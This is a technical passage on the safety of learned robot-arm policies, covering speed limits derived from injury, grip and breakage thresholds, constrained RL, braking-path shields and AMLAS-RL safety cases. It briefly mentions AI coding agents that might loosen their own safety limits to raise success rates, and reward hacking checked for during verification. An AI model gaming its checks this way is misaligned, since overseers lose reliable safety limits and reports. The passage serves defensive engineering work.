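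Stopping a sideways move requires less grip than stopping a downward one, because the braking force acts at right angles to the weight. For the oily object, the permitted deceleration rises from 0.2 m/s² downward to 1.9 m/s² sideways, and the permitted speed from 0.14 to 0.44 m/s. Since the policy might command a move in any direction, the limit has to be the downward speed of 0.14 m/s.

At a friction coefficient of 0.245, the fingers can only just hold the 2 kg object when it is still, and below that no speed is safe. If the coefficient is 0.25, a little more oil is enough to make the object fall. Engineers working this close to the limit need a stronger grip or a rougher finger surface, because a lower speed would not help.

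A speed limit protects the grip only if the arm also brakes gently. An emergency stop at 5 m/s² would shake the oily object loose at almost any speed. Stopping from 0.14 m/s without dropping it takes about 0.7 seconds, which could be too long if a hand is in the way. The 2025 standard includes safety functions that limit stopping time and distance. For a poorly gripped object, engineers have to choose a speed low enough that the arm can brake gently and still meet those limits.

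### Fragile objects and the overall limit

A fragile object limits how hard the fingers can squeeze, and so how fast the arm can brake. Suppose a 1 kg glass flask breaks if each finger presses with more than 15 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the arm can move at up to 0.47 m/s and still stop within 5 centimetres, compared with 1.49 m/s at the full 40 newtons.

The flask can also break when the arm sets it down too fast, because the glass is then trapped between the arm and the table, like a clamped hand. If the flask breaks at 0.1 J, the speed limit is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1 / 5.26} = 0.19$ m/s.

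The table gives the formulas' results for four illustrative objects. The friction coefficient is 0.25 for the oily block and 0.4 for the rest.

| Object | Injures a clamped hand above | Slips above | Breaks on contact above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic pellet, 0.02 kg | 0.48 m/s | No practical limit | No practical limit |
| Oily steel block, 2 kg | 0.40 m/s | 0.14 m/s | No practical limit |
| Glass flask, 1 kg | 0.43 m/s | 0.47 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
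| Cut metal strip, 0.2 kg | 0.09 m/s | No practical limit | No practical limit |

The worst-case object is the strip for injuries, the block for drops and the flask for breakage. The strip sets the overall limit of 0.09 m/s, although it weighs a tenth as much as the block. If no hand can be inside the glovebox while the arm moves, the first column no longer applies and the block sets the limit at 0.14 m/s. But the strip could still cut one of the gloves in the wall, and that harm would need its own threshold.

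Without a list of objects, the engineers would have to assume an object that combines the worst properties. An object as heavy and oily as the block and as fragile as the flask has no safe speed, because 15 newtons per finger can't hold it. To still use the method, the engineers would have to find out more about the contents or let the arm lift only objects that pass a test first.

### Converting the limit into joint speeds

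Any part of the arm can hit a person, and a seven-joint arm can swing its elbow while its hand stays still, so each link needs a speed limit. Thumm and colleagues note that the links of most collaborative robots are rounded and cause only blunt contact, so the elbow can have a higher limit than a hand that holds a blade.

A point at distance $r$ from a joint's axis moves at $r\omega$ when that joint turns at $\omega$ radians per second. When several joints turn at once, their contributions can add up, so a safe condition is

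$$\sum_i r_i\, |\omega_i| \le v_{\text{lim}}$$

where $r_i$ is the greatest distance from the axis of joint $i$ to any part of the arm or object that the joint moves.

Suppose a six-joint arm has lever arms of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1 metres, which add up to 2.9 metres. For a limit of 0.10 m/s, each joint could turn at 0.034 radians per second, or about two degrees per second. If only the base joint turned, it could go more than three times as fast. Software that multiplies each joint's speed by its lever arm and checks the total in every control cycle therefore allows faster motion than a fixed cap on each joint. It can allow faster motion still by using the lever arms for the arm's current pose instead of their maximum values.

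Length is another property of the worst-case object, because a policy can command a joint speed that is safe for a pellet but far too fast for the tip of a rod. If the arm holds a strip that sticks out 30 centimetres beyond the gripper, each lever arm could grow by 0.3 metres. The sum of the lever arms would rise to 4.7 metres, and the speed cap on each joint would fall to 0.021 radians per second.

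When a command exceeds the limit, the software should slow all the joints by the same factor. If it slowed only the fastest joint, the hand would leave its intended path and might hit something the policy had steered around.

### Where the limit has to be enforced

The speed limit belongs outside the policy, between its output and the motors. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) likewise argues that, for robots that work beside people, every command must comply with the standard at the level of motion control. Penalizing speed during training is not enough, because the policy may still move the arm too fast in a situation that training did not cover.

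Even when the commanded speed is limited, the arm can exceed it if a motor controller overshoots or an electronic part fails. The 2025 standard therefore includes a safety function that monitors the robot's actual speed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the safety functions of Class II robots must meet performance level d, a reliability rating, or an equivalent. Ferraro and colleagues explain that one way to comply is to show that dangerous failures happen less than once in about 2.3 million hours.

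When inspectors measure the force of a collision, DGUV requires them either to switch off any speed limit that is not a safety function or to assume the highest speed the robot could reach. They therefore could not rely on a constant that scales the policy's commands, like the one Azimi and colleagues used, unless it was part of a safety function.

The monitor also takes time to react. Suppose a fault makes the hand accelerate at 5 m/s² and braking starts 20 milliseconds after the speed passes the monitor's threshold. The hand gains 0.1 m/s in that time, so with a threshold of 0.10 m/s it reaches 0.20 m/s and carries four times the permitted energy. No threshold would keep this arm below 0.10 m/s, so the engineers would need a monitor that reacts within a few milliseconds, or motors and gears too weak to accelerate the arm so quickly.

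### Why a fixed limit is attractive

A fixed limit also covers causes of excess speed that appear only after testing. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) pruned OpenVLA, deleting some of its weights so that it would fit on a robot's small onboard computer. In simulated household tasks, the model's success rate fell from 85.2% to zero, and the share of unsafe attempts rose from 33.4% to 46.4% with one pruning method and 51.6% with another.

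A speed limit would not have prevented all of those attempts, which also included collisions and joints that turned too far. But pruning does not affect a limit enforced outside the network. Jabbour and colleagues counted any object moving faster than 1.0 m/s as unsafe. That threshold is reasonable for detecting a thrown bowl in a simulator but far too high for contact with people, since a reflected mass of 4.26 kg carries 2.1 J at that speed, over 100 times the limit for a clamped edge.

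Testing a speed limit is also much easier than testing a policy, which can take tens of thousands of trials. Engineers drive the arm into a measuring device at the highest permitted speed, in the worst pose and with the worst object. Thumm and colleagues ran similar tests with four contact shapes and the settings for five body parts, repeating each combination five times. In all 100 collisions, the force stayed below the limit they had calculated from the permitted energy. Their software chose the speeds, but a fixed limit relies on the same conversion from energy to force, which the results support. The tests did not check the injury thresholds themselves.

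DGUV lists changes to the program and to the parts among the reasons to check the forces again, and retraining a policy changes the program. But if engineers measured the forces at the enforced maximum speed, their results remain valid after retraining unless the new policy can cause a kind of contact they did not measure. A new part must always be assessed, because it may be the new worst case.

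### The cost in speed

The main argument against a fixed limit is that it slows the arm even when it handles harmless objects. In simulations by Thumm and colleagues, an arm limited to 0.25 m/s covered 38.5% of the path that an unrestricted arm covered in the same time. At 0.10 m/s, it would cover about 15% if it spent nearly all its time at the limit. Controllers that slow the arm only when someone is near lose less time, but they have to measure where people are.

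Engineers can recover some of the speed by changing the objects or the gripper. In the example above, if operators remove the metal strip by hand, the limit rises from 0.09 to 0.14 m/s. If rubber pads on the fingers then raise the block's friction coefficient to 0.4, the block no longer slips easily, and the limit rises to 0.19 m/s, set by the flask. Packing the flask in a padded cradle that prevents breakage would raise the limit to 0.40 m/s, more than four times the original. Each change raises the limit only as far as the next-worst object allows, so engineers can also use the calculation to decide which change to make first.

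Some objects are better handled by a method other than a speed limit. DGUV advises against using large, angular or heavy workpieces where people may touch the moving robot, and says that the pressure from clamped edges usually determines the limit. An arm could also use a low limit for unidentified objects and a higher one for objects it has weighed and recognised. The higher limit would then depend on correct recognition, which the fixed limit was meant to avoid.

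A policy can work as well at a lower speed. The block-lifting policy of Azimi and colleagues still worked when they scaled its speed down for the real arm. Other tasks, such as throwing, depend on speed. When software slows the arm down, a policy trained without the limit may also encounter situations that were not in its training. Training with the limit in place avoids that mismatch.

### Objects outside the assumed set

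The speed limit is only as reliable as the list of objects used to set it. If the arm picks up an object that the list doesn't cover, how badly the limit fails depends on the type of harm. Suppose engineers set a limit of 0.08 m/s for sharp objects of up to 2 kg, and the arm picks up one of 5 kg. A clamped hand would then have to absorb 0.030 J, about 50% more than the threshold, which is a real but gradual increase in risk.

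Grip sets a stricter limit. With 40 newtons per finger and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the fingers can hold at most 3.3 kg, so the 5 kg object would slip out during the lift at any speed. An object that is too heavy to hold at least falls from a low height at the start of the lift, before the arm has swung it across the box. A slow first lift with a force check, like the one that can reveal a heavy pellet, would catch most such objects without a fall.

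No comparable check exists for sharpness. The 0.02 J threshold applies to the edge shape that Kirschner and colleagues tested, and a needle or broken glass may be sharper. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle causes sharp pain at an energy that is harmless from a foam ball. If a box might contain needles, the engineers may find that contact is unsafe at any useful speed, and would then have to keep hands out of the box.

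### Harms that speed does not govern

An arm that puts radioactive waste in the wrong container does the same harm at any speed. Moving slowly gives an operator more time to notice, but the York team assumed that no operator would be there to step in. Moving a hot or radioactive object slowly can even make some harms worse, because it exposes the gripper and everything nearby for longer.

A speed limit also doesn't reliably limit steady crushing force. Once the arm has trapped a hand and stopped, it has no kinetic energy, but its motors may still be pushing. In the simple controller described earlier, torque is proportional to the gap between target and measured velocity, so a lower target also means a weaker push. Many controllers instead increase the torque for as long as the joint fails to move. A joint torque of 100 newton-metres produces a force of 200 newtons half a metre from the joint,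 well above the steady limit of 140 newtons for a hand. The robot therefore needs a separate limit on force or torque. DGUV asks for safe monitoring of force, speed and position together, and for a way to free a trapped person, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

The formulas use the speed at which the arm and the body approach each other. The calculations above assume that the person is still, but a limit on the robot's speed does not limit the person's. Safety engineers commonly assume that a hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a 0.6 kg hand has 0.77 J of kinetic energy, nearly 40 times the threshold for a clamped edge and about twice the threshold for a free one. Someone who reaches quickly into the workspace can therefore be cut by a blade held by a stationary arm.

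## Safety constraints in training and checks on each action

A fixed speed limit slows the arm even when nobody is near it. Engineers can recover much of the lost speed by training the policy to avoid dangerous motions, or by adding software that checks each motion against the positions of people nearby. Training makes dangerous motions rarer, while a check can rule some of them out if its assumptions hold.

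### A penalty or a limit

The simplest way to train a cautious policy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision. As the earlier example of an arm carrying a part showed, the right penalty depends on how collision risk grows with speed, which designers rarely know. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLAs inside a learned world model, adds that a fixed penalty does not limit how unsafe an attempt can be. Training can still favour an attempt that earns a high reward but is less safe than the designers would accept.

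Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and cost apart. Each step has a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an attempt, the designers choose a limit $d$ and look for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual solution method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, turns the limit back into a penalty, but one that training adjusts:

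$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)\right]$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training improves the policy at the current price, then updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\right)$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average cost in the latest attempts and $\eta$ is a step size. If collisions exceed the limit, the penalty for them rises and the policy slows the arm down. If they stay below it, the penalty falls and the arm can speed up again.

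Suppose the designers of the part-carrying arm accept one collision in 10,000 trips, so they set $d = 0.0001$. The multiplier then has to rise to about 112,000, which is the penalty they could not have calculated in advance. At that penalty, the arm moves at about 4.5 centimetres per second.

Such a low limit is hard to train for. With 1,024 attempts per batch and a collision rate exactly at the limit, about 90% of batches contain no collision, so the Lagrange multiplier drifts down for several batches and then jumps. Multipliers also tend to oscillate when unsafe events are common. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings by treating the multiplier update as a control problem, though only in simulation. The policy can exceed the limit while the multiplier swings, so Lagrangian methods give a real arm little protection during training.

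Designers can set several limits at once. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a method that fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with a separate limit on each kind of cost. But designers still have to define the costs, and if they don't count dropped objects, a policy can drop objects and still satisfy every limit.

### What a limit on the average permits

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a bound on expected total cost does not guarantee safety in each individual state. For example, suppose the cost of an attempt is the number of newtons by which the arm exceeds a permitted contact force, and the average cost may be at most 0.5. One policy exceeds the permitted force by one newton in half of its attempts, which hardly matters. Another exceeds it by 500 newtons in one attempt out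 of 1,000 and is harmless in the rest. Both average 0.5, so both meet the limit, and training selects the one with the higher return.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, train simulated robot hands with a second limit, on the highest cost at any single step. The software records the highest cost so far, $M_t$, and charges only for increases:

$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0)$$

If the costs in four steps are 2, 1, 5 and 3, the charges are 2, 0, 3 and 0. The charges add up to 5, the highest cost of any single step. In tests of joint control, finger safety and grasping, the method kept to its constraints better than the methods it was compared with, and its task performance was competitive.

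The second limit catches a policy that has little cost for most of an attempt and then one severe moment. However, training still averages each attempt's worst step across all attempts, so the policy with the rare 500-newton error passes again. Another approach limits the average over only the worst attempts, called the conditional value at risk. Over the worst 1% of attempts, the mild policy averages one newton and the other averages 50, so a limit of two newtons would separate them. This limit works only if training includes enough attempts for the rare error to occur.

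### Looking ahead during training

A collision cost becomes nonzero only when the arm hits something, which is too late to prevent the collision. For example, an arm that moves towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 centimetres to stop. At 8 centimetres from the wall, the cost is still zero, but no command can prevent the collision.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a second network, a safety critic, to recognise such situations. It is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when something has gone wrong, such as the distance to the wall. Leaving out a discount factor, the value of a state is

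$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

The value of a state is the smallest margin the arm would have if it behaved as safely as possible from then on. At 12 centimetres from the wall, the value is 2 centimetres because the arm can still stop 2 centimetres short of it. At 8 centimetres, the current margin is positive, but the value is negative because the arm can no longer stop before hitting the wall.

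In states where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training optimizes only the task reward. In other states, it ignores the reward and pushes the policy towards safer actions. A multiplier applies a safety penalty in every state, which can make the policy overly cautious even where the safety margin is large. The margins come from a vision-language model that scores camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

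Averaged over five test environments, the total safety cost was 57% lower than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Three of the environments involve only navigation, and just one is a tabletop task for a fixed arm, so the average is weak evidence about robot arms. Despite the method's name, the finished policy runs without a shield. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that limited data and the image scores introduce errors into the critic. The policy improves on SafeVLA's average safety cost, but the method does not bound the safety cost of any single attempt.

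### Contact forces in a handover

A fixed penalty can still work well if designers test several versions. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a simulated UR3e arm to pick small objects off a person's palm, where some contact with the hand is unavoidable. They set the highest acceptable force at 50 newtons. Apart from terms for smoothness and approach, the final reward for a contact with force $F$ is

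$$500 + 2\,(50 - F)$$

This formula gives a positive reward up to 300 newtons, so the controller still receives a reward for a contact at five times the limit. The reward also changes by the same amount from 49 to 51 newtons as from 9 to 11, so the threshold has no effect on training.

The policy nevertheless learned to use less force. When the reward covered only reaching the object, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded 50 newtons. Adding a force term reduced this to 13%, and the full reward reduced it to 0.2%. The table compares the final policy with two constrained methods in 1,000 simulated episodes.

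| Method | Success | Mean force (standard deviation) | Rate of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL, fixed penalty | 87% | 9.9 N (14.7) | 0.2% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33% | 6.1 N (44.0) | 2.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, adjustable multiplier | 56% | 14.8 N (29.6) | 0.2% |

Constrained Policy Optimization had the lowest mean force but the most violations, which shows that a low average can hide frequent violations. Mulkana and colleagues chose their reward weights by comparing five versions and describe no similar search for the other methods, so the table does not show that penalties are better than constraints in general.

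They then tested the policy on a real arm with 12 people and five objects. In all 360 handovers, the contact force stayed below 10 newtons, and in 95% of them it stayed below 7. Software outside the policy also capped the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules, which corresponds to a speed of about 0.8 metres per second for the assumed mass of 0.93 kg.

That cap probably does not explain the low forces. In the spring model used earlier for contact limits, a clamped hand with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre that absorbs 0.30 joules experiences

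$$F = \sqrt{2 \times 75{,}000 \times 0.30} \approx 212 \text{ N}$$

The arm must therefore have approached well below its maximum speed, or the open palms must have given way easily. The researchers had also asked participants to be cautious, and some moved their hands to help. None of the 360 trials had a violation, which would put the violation rate below about 0.8% if the trials were independent. The true bound is weaker because each person contributed 30 trials.

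### A shield built on braking paths

None of these training methods rules out a collision. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, added a shield that lets a simulated six-joint arm move only if it can stop before a person could reach it. The policy chooses a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds and works as follows:

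1. It plans a short piece of motion towards the policy's target.
2. It appends a braking path, which follows the same route and ends in a complete stop.
3. It encloses everywhere the arm could be during this motion in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
4. It does the same for the person, starting from their measured position and letting every body part move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction.
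5. If the arm's capsules and the person's capsules never overlap before the arm has stopped, the arm executes the short piece. Otherwise it follows the last braking path that passed the check.

With the braking limits in this experiment, a joint turning at 2 radians per second takes about 0.225 seconds to stop. A hand can travel 45 centimetres in that time, so the person's capsules extend that far by the end of the stop. The whole check takes half a millisecond on average.

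The proof that the arm stays safe is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it has a verified braking path at the start of some cycle. If the new plan passes the check, the arm executes its first piece, and the new plan supplies a verified braking path for the next cycle. If the new plan fails, the arm follows the old braking path, which the shield has already checked all the way to the stop. In both cases the arm begins the next cycle either at rest or with a verified way to stop. The old check remains valid even though the person has moved, because it covered every place they could reach before the arm stopped.

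The proof holds for any motion the policy proposes, including one caused by a bad reward, a learning error or an unfamiliar scene.

The braking path extends the protection beyond the next step. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes ATACOM, a method that instead changes the set of available actions so that each one respects constraints such as joint limits. It kept violations low in simulated air hockey, but its developers say that it ensures safety only step by step. They compare the problem to prey that dodges every predator and still ends up surrounded. A shielded arm cannot run out of safe options in this way, because it can always stop and a stopped arm counts as safe in the proof, although a person can still walk into it.

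Thumm and Althoff tested the shield with a recording of a person who walks to a table and uses a wrench. With random targets, an unshielded policy hit the person in about 20% of episodes, but the shielded arm never hit the person while moving. Both reached the target in about 65% of episodes. Most of the shielded policy's failures happened because the person blocked the way until time ran out. In about 10% of episodes, the person walked into the stopped arm. In a second test, the person stood in the direct path. The shielded policy learned to go around, but the unshielded one never did and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training.

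The shield does not check whether the gripper can hold its load during a stop. The joints in this experiment can brake at 10 radians per second squared, which slows an object 0.9 metres from the axis at 9 m/s². The 2 kg object in the earlier grip example slips above 6.2 m/s² on a downward move. Halving the braking rate would prevent this slip, but the stop would take about 0.41 seconds, during which a person could cover more than 80 centimetres. The arm would then have to stop for people much further away.

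### Allowing slow contact

An arm that must stop before any possible contact spends much of its time waiting when someone works beside it. SARA shield, the later system by Thumm and colleagues, also allows plans in which the arm might touch a person, as long as the arm's kinetic energy on contact is below the limit for the body part touched.

Because a free contact permits more energy than a clamped one for sharp tools, the software determines which kind is possible. It can rule out clamping against a table or wall in any of these cases:

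- the person cannot reach that surface during the planned motion;
- the gap between the arm and the surface stays wider than the body part;
- every point on the relevant part of the arm moves away from the surface.

Similar tests cover pinching between two parts of the arm. If two hands could lie on top of each other, the software treats them as one thicker body part. When it cannot rule out clamping, it applies the limit for clamped contact. For a tool with an edge near a hand, ruling out clamping raises the permitted energy from 0.02 to 0.375 joules, which allows 4.3 times the speed.

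To measure the benefit, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. This gave 30 recordings of three minutes each. They then simulated a pick-and-place motion alongside each recording and measured how much of the unrestricted path the arm completed.

| Method | Path completed, blunt tool | Path completed, sharp tool |
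|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Fixed limit of 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, all contacts treated as clamped | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

Most of the gain over stopping comes from allowing slow contact, and distinguishing clamped from free contact adds another ten points. The people in the recordings could not react to the arm because it was not moving, but the results were similar when someone worked beside the real moving arm, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping.

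All 100 clamped collisions described earlier stayed within the force limits, but Thumm and colleagues entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so these tests did not check whether the tracking system would have found it. To test free contact, they let the arm hit pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kg and calculated the transferred energy from the height of the swing. It stayed below the limit in every case. A pendulum absorbs all of the arm's energy only if the collision is perfectly elastic and the masses match, so the arm may have carried more energy than it transferred. The researchers suspect that the faster collisions were not elastic.

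SARA shield limits only the first impact. To release a trapped hand, the researchers added a force sensor and a reaction that takes up to 100 milliseconds.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof for SARA shield requires the position of every person, with a known maximum error and delay. The researchers got these positions from a motion-tracking system in a laboratory. If the sensors miss somebody, the shield plans as if that person were not there. In a glovebox, the arm's own cameras would have to track hands in thick gloves, because the York team assumed that no outside sensor would help.

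The proof also assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, whereas the 2022 shield allowed for 2 metres per second. During a stop of 0.225 seconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 9 centimetres further than SARA shield allows for.

The software also requires a map of every surface that could trap a person. If someone leaves a heavy box on the table and the map doesn't include it, the software may classify a contact that pins a person against the box as free and permit several times the safe speed.

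Finally, the software needs the shape of the tool and the masses of the arm's parts. An unfamiliar object in the gripper can make all of these figures wrong. A rod that sticks out 30 centimetres lies outside the capsule around the gripper, so its tip can hit a person's hand without the shield detecting an overlap. If the engineers have specified a blunt tool and the arm picks up a cut metal strip, the shield permits about 25 times too much energy in a clamped contact. A 2 kg object raises the energy of an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kg by almost half, and the shield does not count this increase.

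Engineers can protect against this by entering the worst-case object as the tool. Sharpness made almost no difference in the simulated study, where the arm completed 92.5% of its path with sharp tools and 92.6% with blunt ones, because most possible contacts were free. Under a fixed speed limit, changing from a blunt surface to an edge cuts the speed by a factor of five. Allowing for long objects would probably reduce path completion more, since larger capsules overlap with people more often.

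### Compliant control and workspace limits

If tracking fails, the low-level controller determines how hard the arm pushes. A compliant controller makes the hand behave as if a spring connected it to its target:

$$F = K(x_d - x) - D\dot{x}$$

Here $x_d$ is the target position, $x$ the actual position, $K$ the stiffness and $D$ the damping. If an obstacle blocks the hand 4 centimetres short of its target, the hand pushes with 20 newtons at a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, and with 200 newtons at 5,000 newtons per metre.

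Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, showed how this can contain an error caused by an unfamiliar object. They trained a policy in simulation to wipe ink off a whiteboard and ran it on a real Franka arm. When they put black styrofoam, which had not appeared in training, on the board, the arm swerved right and hit a plastic bottle that one of them was holding.

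The controller estimates outside forces from the joint readings a thousand times a second. When it detects a collision along the arm, it stops correcting the arm's posture in the direction of the contact, while the hand continues its task. In a demonstration, the contact force was about a third of that with an ordinary compliant controller, and the bottle kept its shape. The demonstration did not measure how often the controller fails.

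In this design, the policy also chooses the stiffness, so an error that sends the arm the wrong way could also make it stiff. Engineers would need to cap the stiffness outside the policy. Thumm and colleagues point out that reactions to detected contact come too late to reduce the first peak of force much. Compliance therefore complements a speed or energy limit, which controls that peak.

Training on real arms needs such protection from the start. In ENPIRE, where AI coding agents improve policies on eight two-armed stations without supervision, Xiao and colleagues restrict each arm's positions and motions to a safe range. If the arm leaves that range, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets itself. The agents write these limits with human feedback in a first stage and cannot change them afterwards. Otherwise, an agent trying to raise the success rate could do so by loosening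 them.

The gripper also has a torque limit, so a misaligned pin makes it stall instead of breaking the part. The arm's joints use ordinary position control, and the gripper's limit does not restrict how hard a link can push against something. Workspace limits do not protect a person inside the permitted space, and they need a buffer at least as wide as the arm's stopping distance.

### Learned filters and unfamiliar states

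Software can calculate where an arm and a person could be, but no simple formula predicts whether a carton will slip or a liquid will spill. For such hazards, engineers can use a learned safety critic as a filter while the arm runs. The filter allows the policy's action if the critic gives it a high enough value, and otherwise substitutes an action with a higher value. Tayal and Nambi mention recent work that adds filters based on the same reachability theory to already trained policies that use camera images.

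Like the policy, the critic is a network that outputs a number for every input. It can therefore rate a situation as safe merely because its training included nothing similar. One remedy is to count unfamiliar states as unsafe. If $u(s)$ is a novelty score and $\kappa$ the highest acceptable score, the engineers replace the safety margin with

$$\ell'(s) = \min\left(\ell(s),\; \kappa - u(s)\right)$$

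and train the critic on that. An ordinary detector raises an alarm once the scene is already unfamiliar. A filter trained on $\ell'$ can intervene earlier, while the arm still has a familiar way out. If pushing a stack of boxes any further would tilt it to an angle absent from the training data, for example, the filter stops the push before the stack tilts.

This makes the filter too cautious in unfamiliar but harmless situations. If a new, harmless can is on the table from the start, every state is unfamiliar and no action has an acceptable value, so the robot needs a separate fallback. Like a detector, a filter that relies on images also misses a heavy pellet before contact. Because the critic can be wrong, the induction argument for the braking-path shield does not apply to a learned filter, so engineers have to test the filter statistically, as they would test a policy.

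### Does the policy come to rely on the shield?

A policy that trains behind a shield never encounters the collisions that the shield prevents. In Thumm and Althoff's training procedure, the software stores the target that the policy proposed and what happened after the shield intervened. If the policy steers towards a person, the stored outcome is a stop. The policy loses one point per step until the arm reaches its goal, so it learns that such a motion wastes time but not that it is dangerous.

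That penalty gives the policy some reason to avoid interventions, and it may explain why the shielded policy learned to go around the person. But Thumm and Althoff never ran that policy without the shield, so their results do not show how it would behave alone. Mulkana and colleagues instead trained their policy without a shield and added the energy cap afterwards, so the policy had to learn gentle contact by itself. In simulation with some randomness in its actions, it still produced occasional bursts of speed that the cap removed.

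A policy's reliance on its shield matters because shields can fail. If the tracking system loses a person's hand in one attempt in 1,000, a policy that would collide in 20% of attempts without the shield causes one collision in 5,000 attempts, compared with one in 500,000 for a policy that would collide in 0.2%. Both figures assume that the tracking and policy failures are independent, which is optimistic because clutter that hides a hand from the cameras may also confuse the policy.

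Engineers can directly measure how much a finished policy relies on the shield by running it in simulation with the shield off. On the real arm, they can record how often the shield intervenes. If that rate rises after retraining, the new policy relies on the shield more than the old one, even if neither has caused a collision.

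## Building the safety case and meeting the standards

A speed limit, a shield and a detector each protect against some failures, and only if certain assumptions hold. A safety case sets out the claims made for each protection and the assumptions behind them, so that an assessor can check whether the protections together make the arm acceptably safe.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the claims and evidence beneath it. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) uses this notation to outline an early safety case for reinforcement learning. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, which requires definitions of "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. Beneath it are four claims: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its behaviour safely, it can otherwise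 move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is safe. The outline was intended for systems that keep learning during use. If an arm's policy is frozen, its behaviour changes when engineers retrain it, so they can check the new policy before it moves the arm.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Bragg and Habli left the evidence for those claims to later work. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for collecting such evidence in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. At each stage, the team fills in a standard argument with the evidence it has just produced. If the team finds that a requirement does not hold, it goes back to an earlier stage.

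| Stage | Main results | Change from AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that developers can train and test against | They cover sequences of actions, not single outputs |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, a training plan and two test plans | The plans replace fixed datasets |
| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward function |
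| 5. Verification | Results from a separate team | Tests follow a verification plan and look for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log covers the steps that led to a fault |

The biggest change is in the third stage. In supervised learning, an assessor can inspect the examples before training begins. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, so the assessor has to examine the simulator, which generates the training situations, and the plan for using it.

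The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, completeness and balance, and Imrie and colleagues apply them to the simulator and the training plan. For a glovebox arm, relevance would mean that the simulated camera images resemble the real ones, and accuracy would mean realistic friction and motor delays. A simulator that contained only light pellets would be incomplete, however accurately it modelled them. Balance depends on the training plan, which has to make the policy explore widely and return to situations it has encountered too rarely.

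However, even with a good simulator and plan, the policy's experience also depends on the reward, which influences where the policy explores. Developers do not design the reward until the fourth stage. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work.

Developers write a test plan for their own use, while a separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from them during development. This stops the developers from tuning the policy to the final tests.

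### The wheeled-vehicle example

The published example of AMLAS-RL is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle, not an arm. The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. Its policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The team derived three requirements:

- the vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions;
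- it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones;
- it hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 more with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The team also used model checking, in which software calculates the probability of each outcome in a simplified model of the vehicle. It built that model from another 5,000 trials.

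| Measure | Required | Internal test | General verification | Start near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle would have passed on the general tests alone, but it missed two of its requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the third stage, and the vehicle never reached deployment.

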